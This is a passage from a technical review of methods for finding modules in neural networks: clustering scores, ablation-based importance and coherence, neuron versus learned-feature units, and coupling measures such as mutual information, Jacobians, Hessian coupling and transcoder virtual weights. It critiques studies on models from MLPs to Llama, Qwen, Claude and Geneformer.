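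To find groups, they removed each unit's similarity to itself from the table and searched for the grouping with the highest Q. The search started from a spectral method, then reassigned randomly chosen units one at a time, sometimes accepting a slightly lower Q to escape a poor solution. The search also determined the number of clusters, which was rarely more than six for a layer of 64 units. They trained 270 MLPs, each with two hidden layers of 64 units, on handwritten digits, using 30 settings of L1 penalty, L2 penalty and dropout. They kept the 249 networks that reached 80 per cent accuracy and added 500 untrained ones for comparison.

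Dropout raised Q more than either weight penalty did, although Lange and colleagues had expected it to lower Q by spreading each function over many units. The number of clusters hardly changed, but units within a cluster became more alike. They concluded that dropout makes these units near-copies of one another, perhaps so that one can stand in when another is off, and they write that this "has little to do with the common-sense definition" of a module. This redundancy may also explain why the dropout-trained networks of Filan and colleagues had the widest gap between their n-cut and that of their shuffles. If so, the better score of those networks reflects redundancy more than a division of labour.

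They had also expected the eight measures to agree broadly on which units belong together. Measures of the same kind usually did agree, and normalising made little difference. But upstream and downstream measures produced clearly different clusters in the same layer of the same network, and training reduced this difference only slightly. The downstream measures already agreed with one another in untrained networks, so their agreement is not evidence that training had organised anything. The upstream measures agreed with one another only after training.

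The networks were very small, and Lange and colleagues were unsure whether recognising digits has a meaningful modular solution. They also doubted that Q's null model, in which links are rewired at random, suits a table of similarities. The study compares proxies with one another and not with ablations, so it does not show which kind is better. Still, a group's job includes both what it responds to and what it does as a result, so if only one kind of measure supports a cluster, there is evidence for only one of the two.

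Similarity may also be the wrong criterion, because the parts of a working mechanism often differ. One neuron might detect a negation, another might detect an adjective, and a third might combine the two. They need not respond alike or affect the same outputs, so clustering by similarity would tend to separate them and group each with its near-copies. Lange and colleagues define a module as a cluster of units that function similarly, but they offer this as a workable basis for experiments, not as an answer to what a module is.

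### Importance and coherence

Hod and colleagues had already tested clusters by removing them. They started from an idealised modular network in which every sub-task is necessary and a single group of neurons carries it out and does nothing else. Removing such a group should harm performance, a property they call importance. Its neurons should also respond to the same input features, a property they call coherence.

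They divided each network into 16 clusters, or 32 for networks trained on ImageNet, using either weights or activation correlations. They clustered either the whole network at once or each layer with its neighbours. Because layers at different depths do different things, they split any cluster that spanned several layers into one piece per layer. They compared each piece with 19 random sets of the same number of neurons from the same layer.

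Importance is the fall in test accuracy when the piece is switched off. Coherence with respect to classes is the difference between the largest and smallest falls in accuracy across image classes after the same switch-off. Coherence with respect to images is how strongly the whole piece responds to an image optimised to excite it as much as possible.

Each piece thus has a rank among 20, which converts to a percentile *p* between 0.025, if it beats all 19 random sets, and 0.975, if it loses to all of them. The Fisher statistic combines the *n* pieces of a network:

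Fisher statistic = −(1/*n*) × sum of log *p*

If clusters were no different from random sets, all ranks would be equally likely and the statistic would average 0.98. If every piece beat all its random sets, it would be 3.69. Because of the logarithm, pieces that beat their random sets influence the statistic far more than pieces that lose to them. If three pieces in ten beat every random set and the other seven lost to every one, the statistic would be 1.12, which is above the chance average even though most pieces are worse than random.

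The team therefore reported an average effect as well, the mean of 2*x*/(*x* + *μ*), where *x* is a piece's score and *μ* is the mean score of its random sets. A value of 1 means no difference, and 1.05 means about 10 per cent higher. These are the results for whole-network clustering, with the Fisher statistic first and the average effect second:

| Network and data | Clustered by | Importance | Coherence by class | Coherence by image |
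|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, digits | weights | 2.13; 1.12 | 0.91; 0.70 | 1.32; 1.00 |
| MLP, digits | activations | 1.46; 0.88 | 1.00; 0.65 | 1.34; 1.02 |
| Small convolutional network, digits | weights | 1.29; 0.84 | 0.84; 0.53 | 1.10; 1.00 |
| Small convolutional network, digits | activations | 1.73; 1.08 | 0.70; 0.54 | 1.09; 0.93 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | weights | 1.50; 0.68 | 2.12; 0.41 | 1.46; 0.87 |
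| VGG, CIFAR-10 | activations | 1.40; 0.93 | 0.97; 0.68 | 2.34; 1.33 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | weights | 2.54; 1.21 | 0.49; 0.79 | 1.72; 1.04 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | activations | 1.89; 1.13 | 0.63; 0.86 | 1.82; 1.07 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | weights | 1.42; 0.93 | 1.13; 0.96 | not tested |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | activations | 1.30; 0.98 | 0.92; 0.98 | not tested |

Including layer-by-layer clustering, there were 20 tests of importance, and the Fisher statistic was above chance in all of them. The average effect was above 1 in only seven tests. It exceeded 1 by more than two standard errors in five, four of which were for a single network, VGG-16. For the CIFAR-10 network clustered by weights, the average effect was 0.68, and a group with that score does about half as much damage as its random counterparts. Clustering therefore found some unusually important groups, but the typical group often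 mattered less than neurons picked at random.

The tests found almost no evidence that clusters were coherent by class. The average effect was below 1 in all 20 tests, so removing a cluster usually affected the classes more evenly than removing random neurons. In VGG-16, removing clusters did more damage overall than removing random sets, but the damage was still spread more evenly across classes. Hod and colleagues also measured how firmly the network assigned each optimised image to a single class, and that score was also near chance. They conclude that clusters perform coherent sub-tasks that are not specific to a class. This is plausible, since a texture detector in a middle layer can serve many classes, but the conclusion relies on the only coherence measure that gave a positive result.

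That measure is not always independent of the clustering method. By far the largest average effects, 1.33 and 1.38, came from the CIFAR-10 network clustered by activations. Those clusters contain neurons whose activations vary together, so it is unsurprising that a single image can excite them all. The score also counts strongly negative inputs as excitation, although a ReLU neuron would then output zero. Clusters from weights are a fairer test, because the researchers did not use activations to form them. On the ImageNet networks, these scored about as well as clusters from activations, and the best average, 1.10, corresponds to a score about a fifth higher than random. This is evidence that wiring reflects what neurons respond to, but the effect is small.

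Hod and colleagues found no clear difference in Fisher statistics between clusters derived from weights and clusters derived from activations. The clusters themselves could still differ, as Lange and colleagues showed that clusterings of the same layer can differ considerably. Hod and colleagues recommend their method as a screening tool for finding groups worth studying. It does not identify a group's sub-task, and they say they cannot be sure that importance and coherence are strong proxies for specialisation a person could understand.

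### Activation modules and module communities in language models

The "Algorithmic Programming" label mentioned earlier comes from Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*. They grouped neurons and texts at the same time in three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. They recorded how strongly each feed-forward neuron was active on each prompt, ignoring sign and averaging over tokens, and standardised the results for each neuron. They then divided the neurons into *K* groups and the prompts into *K* matching groups so as to maximise

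objective = (mean activation inside matched groups) × (balance of group sizes)

The balance term, which is the harmonic mean of the matched groups' sizes in neuron–prompt pairs, prevents a solution with one huge group and many tiny ones. Starting from a rough grouping, the algorithm moves neurons one at a time to whichever group raises the objective most, then does the same with prompts, and repeats both steps until nothing moves.

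Yu and colleagues first compared their method with standard clustering algorithms on this objective. With ten groups in the 7-billion-weight model, it scored 25.2 and the best alternative scored 16.9. The alternatives were not designed to maximise that quantity, so the result shows that the optimiser works but is little evidence that the groups are real. Their heat map, in which each neuron group is most active on its matched prompts, is also little evidence of this, because the algorithm chose the groups to produce that pattern. The search would find some excess activity even in a table of shuffled activations. Comparing the results with those from shuffled tables would show how much of the pattern is due to the search, but they did not report such a comparison.

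Their other score does not depend on the objective. They reduced each prompt to *K* numbers, its average activation in each neuron group, and trained a linear classifier to predict the prompt's category from seven options, such as mathematics, translation or writing. With ten groups, the classifier was right on 75.4 per cent of held-out prompts, compared with 73.4 per cent for the best alternative. With 20 groups, the figures were 81.8 and 79.9 per cent. Guessing would give about 14 per cent.

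This shows that the groups carry information about the type of prompt, but three things weaken it as evidence of modules. The groups beat ordinary clustering by about two percentage points, and there is no result for neurons grouped at random, which might also do well. The data were also already divided into separate blocks, which favoured the method, because Yu and colleagues kept only prompts that fitted exactly one category and took 1,200 from each. This excluded prompts that needed both mathematics and code. Finally, the score measures association, and the team did not ablate any group to check for a causal effect.

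Yu and colleagues' finding that every group matches an interpretable function is weak evidence without a control, because a language model asked for the common theme of a set of prompts will usually supply one. A control could make the same request for randomly chosen prompts. Some labels also describe the prompts more than the group's function. With five groups, one set was labelled "Short, Direct Queries" and another consisted mostly of text in languages other than English.

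In Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, the word "module" has a different meaning. It refers to a single weight matrix, of which each layer of the Llama 2 models they studied has seven. They looked for communities among these matrices in four steps:

1. They took 174 sets of multiple-choice questions and had ChatGPT 3.5 list the cognitive skills, such as planning or working memory, that each of up to 100 questions per set requires.
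2. For each set, they used gradients to estimate which weights mattered least, deleted those, and recorded the fraction of each matrix that survived.
3. They combined the two tables to give every matrix a profile of skills.
4. They linked matrices with similar profiles and found communities with the Louvain method.

They then found that the communities differed in their mix of skills, with p-values below 0.05 in all three models. The test is close to circular, because they had already used the skill profiles to link the matrices. The profiles also depend on ChatGPT's labels for the skills each question requires, which may not match how Llama 2 answers it.

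Bhandari and colleagues also ran two more independent checks, and the communities did poorly on both. They compared communities of skills with standard groupings from cognitive science, such as memory or language, using the adjusted Rand score, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance. The scores lay between −0.05 and 0.08 across the models and pruning levels they tested. They then retrained only the matrices in the community associated with a skill. This changed the weights more than retraining a random selection of matrices of the same size, but gave no clear gain in accuracy, and retraining every matrix worked best.

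They take this as a sign that skills in language models are spread across the network and depend on interaction between its parts. The retraining result is weaker support for that than it may seem, because further training can teach a skill to parts that did not have it before. An ablation would test more directly where the model already keeps a skill. Each weight matrix also serves thousands of neurons, so an average over the whole matrix would not show specialised groups inside it.

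### Neurons or learned features

All of these methods place each unit in exactly one group, which suits units that respond to a single concept. Suppose one group of neurons tracks concept A and another tracks an unrelated concept B, so the correlation between the groups is 0. A neuron that responds equally to both concepts has a correlation of about 0.7 with each group. The algorithm has to assign it to one group, where it adds a strong link to the other. With enough such neurons, the two groups would look like one, or the boundary between them would be arbitrary.

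One response is to change the unit. Researchers at Anthropic argue in the Transformer Circuits Thread that a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, a pattern across many neurons. They call this superposition, and it works when each concept is rare in the data, because few patterns then overlap at once. A researcher can try to recover these directions, called features, by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the model's activations from a few entries at a time in a large dictionary. In Anthropic's 2023 work on a one-layer model, a human rater scored how well each unit could be understood on a scale up to 14. The median score was 0 for neurons and 12 for features.

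Grouping features instead of neurons would let one neuron contribute to several groups. But the groups would then also depend on the network trained to find the features, and would inherit its errors. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025) reports that sparse autoencoders often do badly in tests that intervene on the model, and that their training is not explicitly tied to the model's own computations. It proposes factorising the feed-forward activations directly, which also lets each neuron contribute to several features.

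Neurons may be better units than these early results implied. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computations can be described with as few active feed-forward neurons as autoencoder features. They also used neurons to trace the circuits behind particular behaviours.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations on each run raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons use its output. Most neurons had either a single role or a main role that far outweighed the others.

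They then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Given only this description, another model predicted with 95 per cent accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. In a harder test, the model had to predict a neuron's strong activations token by token. Substituting these predictions for the ablated neuron's activations reversed 73 per cent of the recoverable damage. The second result is more informative because it measures an effect on the model, and because the first test only required distinguishing texts that activate the neuron from random text, which is easy.

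In the informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits that about 90 per cent of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative end of a neuron's range) in Qwen3-32B have one main job. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Cammarata argues that most neurons that seem to mix concepts began with one concept and expanded from it, as when a neuron for "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata describes the essay as a working hypothesis, and its percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations a researcher includes.

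An earlier project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7 per cent of neurons in GPT-2 XL. Cammarata now classes about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons from that model as having a single meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Much of the increase may come from better tools and a different criterion, and thezvi warns in *I Can See Everything* that the 1.7 and 90 per cent figures are not comparable. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, as IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports. Nanda also doubts that understanding some of what a neuron does guarantees a complete picture, since neurons may do something different in combination.

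If most neurons have one main job, fewer of them would tie unrelated groups together, and neurons with two related jobs would do less harm than the example above suggests. The groups would not necessarily be modules, because a neuron with one clear job can still depend on thousands of others. Researchers should also compute similarity differently in this case. Hod and colleagues squared their correlations and Yu and colleagues ignored the sign of activations, so both merged a neuron's two poles, which may do different jobs.

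Weak activations cause a related problem. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons exert most of their influence above the 97th percentile of their activations or below the 3rd. Activations between those percentiles account for about five-sixths of the variance in a rank correlation over a whole dataset. If the finding holds in other networks, correlation clustering mostly groups neurons by activity that hardly affects the output.

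A downstream measure would give less weight to that activity. A preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a learned feature's downstream connections predict whether artificially changing its activity will steer the model's behaviour.

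## Measuring the coupling between parts

Grouping units into candidate modules does not show how much the modules affect one another, so researchers also measure the coupling between two parts, called B and C below. A part can be a neuron, a learned feature, a layer or a cluster.

### Mutual information

Mutual information is the number of bits that the value of one variable reveals, on average, about the value of another:

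I(B;C) = sum over *b*, *c* of P(*b*,*c*) × log₂[ P(*b*,*c*) / (P(*b*) × P(*c*)) ]

P(*b*,*c*) is the share of inputs on which B has the value *b* while C has the value *c*, and P(*b*) and P(*c*) are the shares for each part alone. If B and C vary independently, the fraction always equals 1, so its logarithm and the sum are both 0. To estimate the probabilities, a researcher can sort each activation into, say, ten ranges and count how often each combination of ranges occurs.

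Mutual information detects relations that correlation misses. If C is always the square of B, and B's distribution is symmetric around 0, their correlation is 0 even though B determines C completely. Mutual information can also leave out irrelevant detail. If later units respond only to whether a neuron is positive, the neuron passes on 1 bit when it is positive on half of the inputs and 0.47 bits when it is positive on 90% of them, however many decimal places its activation has.

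Two parts can share information even if neither affects the other. Suppose a network has one track that records whether a picture contains ducks and a separate track that records whether it contains shadows. Changing the duck track never alters the shadow track, so the coupling is zero. But ducks cast shadows, so the two records are correlated. If 40 pictures in 100 contain both, 40 contain neither, 10 contain only ducks and 10 contain only shadows, the tracks share 0.28 bits of information.

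Subtracting the information that two parts, B and C, both share with the network's input removes all the measured coupling between them, not only the portion that arises because both respond to the same input. In an ordinary network, the input determines every activation, so once the input is known, B provides no further information about C, and the corrected score is always 0. Suppose a network receives the number 12 or 24 with equal probability. B divides the number by three, and C adds B's result to the original number. The corrected score is 0 even though C uses B's output.

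### Setting the values of one part

A better repair breaks the tie between B and the input by intervening. The researcher runs the network on a dataset and records how often B takes each value. The researcher then runs it again, each time replacing B's value with one drawn at random from that record, whatever the input, and notes how C responds:

I_do(B→C) = sum over *b*, *c* of P(*b*) × P(*c* | do(B=*b*)) × log₂[ P(*c* | do(B=*b*)) / P_do(*c*) ]

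The "do" is Pearl's notation for setting a variable instead of observing it, and P_do(*c*) is how often C takes the value *c* across all the altered runs. In the arithmetic network, B is set to 4 or 8 regardless of the input, so C is 16, 20, 28 or 32 equally often. Knowing B halves the number of possible values of C, which gives 1 bit of information. In the other network, C does not respond to B.

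| Network | Mutual information | After subtracting what both share with the input | With B's values set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ducks and shadows on separate tracks | 0.28 bits | 0 | 0 |
| A number plus a third of itself | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |

Only the intervention gives the right answer for both networks. But two toy cases are weak support, and the formula is based on intuition rather than a theorem.

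The formula also doesn't specify which values to set. Drawing them from B's recorded values keeps each one realistic but creates combinations that never occur in normal use, such as a pond full of ducks with a duck count of zero. C may respond to these in ways it otherwise never would. *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory* (2020) instead sets a whole layer to maximum-entropy noise, in which every state is equally likely. It calls the mutual information between this noise and the next layer "effective information". Nothing in the network causes the noise, so all the information the two layers share must come from the noise's effect on the next layer.

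The way B's values are chosen can change the result a great deal. Suppose B is a neuron that is on for one token in a thousand, and C copies it exactly. Drawing B's values from its record gives 0.011 bits, because B is almost always off. This is how much information the link carries in ordinary use. Setting B on or off with equal probability gives 1 bit, which is how much the link could carry. A researcher who wants to know whether editing B could disturb C needs the larger figure, since an edit can hold B at a value it rarely takes.

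The formula is also hard to apply to large parts. With ten ranges per neuron, a part with only ten neurons has 10 billion possible states, far too many to count from data. And if B and C each span several layers, signals can pass in both directions, which the formula does not cover.

### Derivatives

Derivatives avoid the need to choose values for B because they measure the effect of an extremely small change to it. The Jacobian between two parts is a table with one entry for each pair of units. Each entry, ∂*c*/∂*b*, is the rate at which a unit in C changes when a unit in B changes slightly. Standard software computes the Jacobian exactly for a given input. It is 0 for the duck and shadow tracks, and unlike mutual information, it distinguishes B's effect on C from C's effect on B.

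The Jacobian between distant layers is hard to estimate from the layers in between. *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures* (Bolshim and Kugaevskikh, 2026) describes a chain of eight layers, each of which can amplify a small change by up to 2.6 times. The whole chain could therefore amplify it by up to 2,088 times, but the actual figure is about 5. The directions that one layer amplifies most need not be the ones the next layer amplifies. In a transformer, the residual stream adds many shorter paths, whose effects can reinforce or cancel one another.

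The size of a Jacobian also depends on the units' scales, so the rescaling of ReLU neurons that altered n-cut and Q alters it too. Bolshim and Kugaevskikh define a normalised score, "geometric coupling", from second derivatives of the loss:

coupling(B,C) = ‖*H*_BC‖ / √(‖*H*_BB‖ × ‖*H*_CC‖)

*H*_BC is the block of the loss Hessian containing ∂²*L*/∂*b*∂*c* for each unit *b* in B and each unit *c* in C. *H*_BB and *H*_CC are the corresponding blocks within each part, and ‖·‖ is again the square root of the sum of squared entries. Lange and colleagues used single Hessian entries to compare units in one layer, while the new score compares whole parts anywhere in the network. The cross term shows whether small changes to both parts together affect the loss more or less than the sum of their separate effects, so it is a small-scale version of ablating two parts together. The division cancels any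 rescaling applied equally to a whole part, but rescaling some of the part's neurons more than others can still change the score.

Software can estimate the size of a block without writing out the full table by multiplying the block by random vectors. Each multiplication takes a few runs of the network. Bolshim and Kugaevskikh computed their measures for small MLPs, a toy attention block and ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights.

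Despite its name, the score does not measure whether one part affects another. It can be positive for two branches that have no path between them but merge later. For example, if the output is B + C and the loss is half the squared error, all three second derivatives are 1. The score is then 1, normally its maximum, although the Jacobian between the branches is 0. In any plain ReLU network with a single output number, any two parts that influence the output on a given input also score exactly 1, because both can affect the loss only through that number.

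The problem is less extreme in language models because they score every possible next token, but it remains. The model converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If two parts each set the score of a different token and do nothing else, and those tokens have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, the parts have a coupling of 0.65. A researcher using this measure to find modules in a language model would therefore count competition between predictions as interaction between mechanisms.

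Both kinds of derivative also miss effects that appear only when the change is large. For example, a ReLU neuron whose total input is B + C − 1.5 is on when B and C are both 1 and off when either is 0. It therefore works as an AND gate, and the effect of each part depends entirely on the other. When the neuron is off, small changes leave it off, so all its derivatives are 0. When it is on, its output changes at the same rate as B or C, but its second derivative is still 0 because the interaction comes from switching between off and on. Averaging over many inputs recovers the first-order effect, since the neuron will be on for some of them.

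A similar failure occurs when a model is almost certain of its answer. Small changes to a part that supports the answer barely affect the output, though removing the part might reverse the answer. Attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing each activation, has the same weakness.

### Links between learned features

Neurons can have several functions, so researchers also measure links between learned features. Sparse autoencoders are awkward for this because features before and after a feed-forward block are connected through the block's neurons, whose responses depend on the input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a feature for Polish surnames. An intervention on one text may show that this feature activates a later one, but not whether English surnames would also activate the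 later feature, or whether the later feature stays off in other texts with Polish surnames.

Their solution is to replace each feed-forward block with a transcoder, a wider network trained to reproduce the block's output from its input while using few features at a time. Each feature has an input direction, which determines how active it becomes for a given state of the residual stream, and an output direction, which it adds to the stream in proportion to its activation. The direct contribution of an earlier feature *s* to a later feature *t* on the same token is then

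contribution = (activation of *s*) × (output direction of *s* · input direction of *t*)

The virtual weight between features *s* and *t* is the dot product of their directions, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. If *s* has an activation of 3 and the dot product is 0.5, *s* adds 1.5 to the input of *t*. Unlike Wang's coefficient, the virtual weight depends on the lengths of the two directions.

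Only the activation depends on the input. Once the transcoders are trained, a researcher can compute the dot products for all pairs of features without running the model on any text. Dunefsky and colleagues used the same method to see which tokens directly excite a feature. For one feature in GPT-2 small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all from European surnames. Transcoder features were about as readable as autoencoder features. The researchers inspected 50 of each without knowing which was which, and could interpret 41 transcoder features and 38 autoencoder features.

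The virtual weight leaves out two other routes by which *s* can influence *t*. Attention heads can carry the signal from *s* to another token, by an amount that depends on the text, and other features can pass it on. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) covered both routes for single prompts in *Circuit Tracing*. They trained transcoders whose features can write to every later layer, on an 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. For each prompt, they built a graph of the active features, linked by their contributions to one another, with the attention patterns held fixed. To measure one feature's influence on another, they scaled the incoming links of each node to add up to 1, then summed the strengths of all paths between the two features.

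They then ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and recorded the effect on later features. The rank correlation between the predicted influence and the measured effect was 0.72, which is better validation than most coupling measures have, but this result covers only features that were active on the prompt. The experiment also held the attention patterns fixed and replaced some later layers' outputs with values computed in advance, so it could not measure every consequence of an ablation. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a direct link is nearly certain to pass such a test, because the intervention uses the same directions as the prediction. The test is therefore informative mainly about effects that pass through other features.

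In their other tests, the change their linear model predicted one layer after a disturbance pointed in a similar direction to the change in the real model, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions. The discrepancies grew substantially over further layers. They compare their model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one point and becomes less accurate further away.

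### Interference and the co-activation correction

Virtual weights are computed without text, so they include links that no text ever uses. The largest set of transcoder features for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, which form about 50 trillion pairs. Even if every direction were random, dozens of these pairs would have dot products more than seven standard deviations from the average. Ameisen and colleagues examined all the links of 1,000 features over about 150 million tokens. A significant proportion of the positive weights above the 99.9999th percentile joined features that were never active together. Some of those pairs may be active together on rare text outside the sample. Strong negative weights are harder to judge, because a feature that suppresses another would keep the two from being active together.

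To remove interference, Ameisen and colleagues multiply each virtual weight by a measure of co-activation. They call the result target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

TWERA(*s*→*t*) = V(*s*,*t*) × E[*aₛ* × *aₜ*] / E[*aₜ*]

V is the virtual weight, *aₛ* and *aₜ* are the two activations, and E is the average over tokens. The fraction is the average activation of *s*, with more weight on tokens where *t* is strongly active. TWERA is 0 if the two features are never active together. For a feature that promotes names of games, sorting by TWERA removed many unrelated features from the top of the list and kept sensible ones, such as a feature for ultimate frisbee.

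TWERA deletes false links, but many virtual weights close to 0 also received strong TWERA values. A link with a weight of 0.01 and a co-activation factor of 50 scores 0.5, while a link with a weight of 1 and a factor of 0.1 scores 0.1. This brings back part of the duck problem, because features that often activate together in the data can appear strongly coupled through a negligible weight. TWERA also handles inhibition badly. If *s* completely suppresses *t*, the two are never active together, so TWERA is 0 even though the link works perfectly.

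In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) conclude that this divergence from the original weights makes TWERA sensitive to the choice of dataset. They use the virtual weights directly but keep only those at least three standard deviations from the average. Because some of these outlier links hold in one context but not in another, they then run the tokens that the links point to through the model and discard any that fail to activate the feature.

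A vision study compared the corrected and uncorrected weights by ablation. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, trained transcoders on three image models and multiplied each virtual weight by the share of cases in which both features are active, a simpler correction than TWERA. For each of 50 image classes, they ablated the ten features with the strongest links in the class's graph and measured classification accuracy:

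| Model | No ablation | Random features | Virtual weight only | Co-activation only | Both multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 60% | 66% | 48% | 50% | 22% |
| DINO | 76% | 73% | 67% | 72% | 62% |
| Supervised ViT | 70% | 66% | 60% | 62% | 44% |

The product found more important features than either factor alone in all three models, so each factor adds information that the other lacks. The five-point gap for DINO is small, given that ablating random features changed CLIP's accuracy by six points. The test is also indirect. It shows that strong corrected links lead to features that matter for the classification, but it does not compare the strength of a link from *s* to *t* with the effect on *t* of ablating *s*.

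Removing interference does not leave a sparse set of links either. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* ranks virtual weights by TWERA, which its team regards as a proxy for their effect on the output. Deleting the lowest-ranked 70 per cent raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats. But the one-layer model's 2.9 million weights had expanded into about 331 million virtual ones, so roughly 100 million links remained.

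### Adding up many links

Measuring the coupling between two modules requires combining many links into one number. The scores for weight graphs add the weights, as n-cut does, or their squares, as C does. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) argues for adding logarithms instead when the links run through different nodes. The argument is based on the number of independent ways a network could change without losing performance, which falls when modules interact.

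Adding the logarithms of link strengths can give a very different result from adding the strengths themselves. Suppose links weaker than 0.01 count as absent, and two modules share two links of strength 0.1. Each link is 10 times the cutoff, and adding the logarithms of these ratios is equivalent to multiplying them, which gives 100. The two links therefore count as much as a single link of strength 1, whereas simple addition would make them equal to one link of 0.2. Under the logarithmic rule, many weak channels between two modules count for much more than under n-cut or C, and the measure depends on where the researcher sets the cutoff.

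### Co-activation and causal tracing compared

Measuring co-activation takes far less compute than intervening, so it would be useful to know whether the two methods find the same links. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) compared them in Geneformer, an 18-layer transformer trained on the gene activity of about 30 million cells. Each input lists one cell's genes, ranked by activity. The comparison used 4,608 sparse autoencoder features per layer.

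For the causal links, Kendiukhov chose 30 features with clear biological labels in each of four layers and ablated them one at a time on 200 cells. A later feature counted as a target if its activation changed by more than half a standard deviation and did so consistently. The co-activation links came from a companion study, *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026), which computes pointwise mutual information:

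PMI(*i*,*j*) = log₂[ P(*i*,*j*) / (P(*i*) × P(*j*)) ]

P(*i*,*j*) is the share of gene positions at which both features are among the 32 most active. The coupling measure is the logarithm from the mutual information formula, applied only to the case where both features are active.

Between 91 and 95 per cent of the causal targets were also co-activation targets. Kendiukhov concludes that this "validates both methods". But the figure means little without the overlap that chance would produce, and the two studies together contain the numbers needed to calculate it. The calculation below counts only features that were active at least once in the companion study's test data:

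| Layers | Co-activation targets | As a share of the later layer's active features | Causal targets | Share that are also co-activation targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 4,101 | 89.6% | 1,113 | 90.6% |
| 5 to 11 | 4,369 | 95.0% | 996 | 94.8% |
| 11 to 17 | 4,205 | 91.8% | 881 | 91.7% |

Nearly every feature in each layer is a co-activation target of some other feature. A random selection of features would therefore overlap with the co-activation targets by 90 to 95 per cent, and the overlap for the causal targets is no higher, within sampling error. This result is no evidence either way on whether co-activation finds causal links.

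The comparison also doesn't match individual links, because the two methods shared no source features and so tested no pair in common. A fair test would use the same source features for both methods and check whether a pair's PMI predicts the effect of ablating one feature on the other.

A later experiment shows that such a test is feasible. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) ablated all 4,065 sufficiently active features in layer 5, in about 18 hours of computing, and found 1.39 million links to three later layers. About 695,000 of them led to layer 6, or 3.7 per cent of the possible pairs. If co-activation links were equally rare, the two sets of pairs would overlap by less than 4 per cent by chance, so an overlap of 90 per cent would be strong evidence.

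The same experiment showed that labelled features are a skewed sample. Eight of the 20 features with the most links had no biological label, so the earlier procedure could not have chosen them. The number of links also depends on the cells used. With the model and its features unchanged, Kendiukhov found an average of 236 links per feature from layer 0 to layer 5 in cells from a leukaemia line, but 75 in cells from a mixture of healthy tissues.

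## Tests on networks whose modules are known or imposed

Kendiukhov could check co-activation only against ablation, because nobody designed Geneformer's internal organisation. In a small network, researchers can design the organisation themselves, so they know the right answer before they measure anything. Some build separate parts into the network or its task and test whether a measure detects them. Measures have usually done so, though sometimes only weakly. Others force a network to score highly for structural modularity and test whether its parts then perform separate functions, but the parts have seldom done so.

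### Finding three separate networks

In *Understanding Community Structure in Layered Neural Networks*, Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2018) built three small networks with no links between them, each with two hidden layers and 15 units per layer. They drew the weights at random and deleted every weight between −1 and 1, about two-thirds of the total. They then fed the three networks random inputs, recorded the outputs and trained one new network on the combined data. The new network started with random weights, so any division into three had to come from the data.

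Their method groups the units of one layer at a time. It marks each link as strongly positive, strongly negative or neither, and puts two units in the same community if they have similar links to the layers before and after. N-cut instead favours groups with strong links inside them.

Every layer of the new network split into three communities, and most links ran between communities that belonged to the same original network. To check the communities, the team replaced one input at a time with its average value and recorded how much each community's activations changed. They also replaced a community's activations with their averages and recorded the change in each output. Each community depended on the inputs of one original network and affected only that network's outputs, so in this case the wiring and the function both matched the known modules.

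This is about the easiest test possible. The three tasks had nothing in common, so links between them could only add error, and the training penalised all weights, which tends to remove useless links. The paper presents the result as diagrams, without a numerical recovery score or a comparison with other methods.

Watanabe and colleagues got less clear results when the task had no planted parts. They trained a network to recognise ten kinds of simple line drawing, such as hearts and arrows. Several communities in the same layer used similar parts of the image or affected similar outputs, which made it hard to say what each one did. They suggest that such communities may be redundant and that fewer would describe the network better.

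### Pictures made of two halves

Filan and colleagues planted the parts in the task and left the network to organise itself. They made images from two pictures side by side, each squeezed to half its width. In one version, both halves showed the same class, and that class was the right answer. In the other, the halves showed unrelated classes, and the right answer was the last digit of the sum of their class numbers, so a 7 beside an 8 gave 5. The second version rewards a division of labour, because one set of neurons could recognise each half and a few more could do the sum. The team therefore expected the networks trained on it to be more clusterable. These are the results after pruning:

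| Pictures | Halves | n-cut | Shuffled copies | Difference | Networks that beat all their shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | same class | 8.92 | 9.04 | 0.11 | 3 of 5 |
| Digits | different classes | 8.46 | 9.18 | 0.72 | 5 of 5 |
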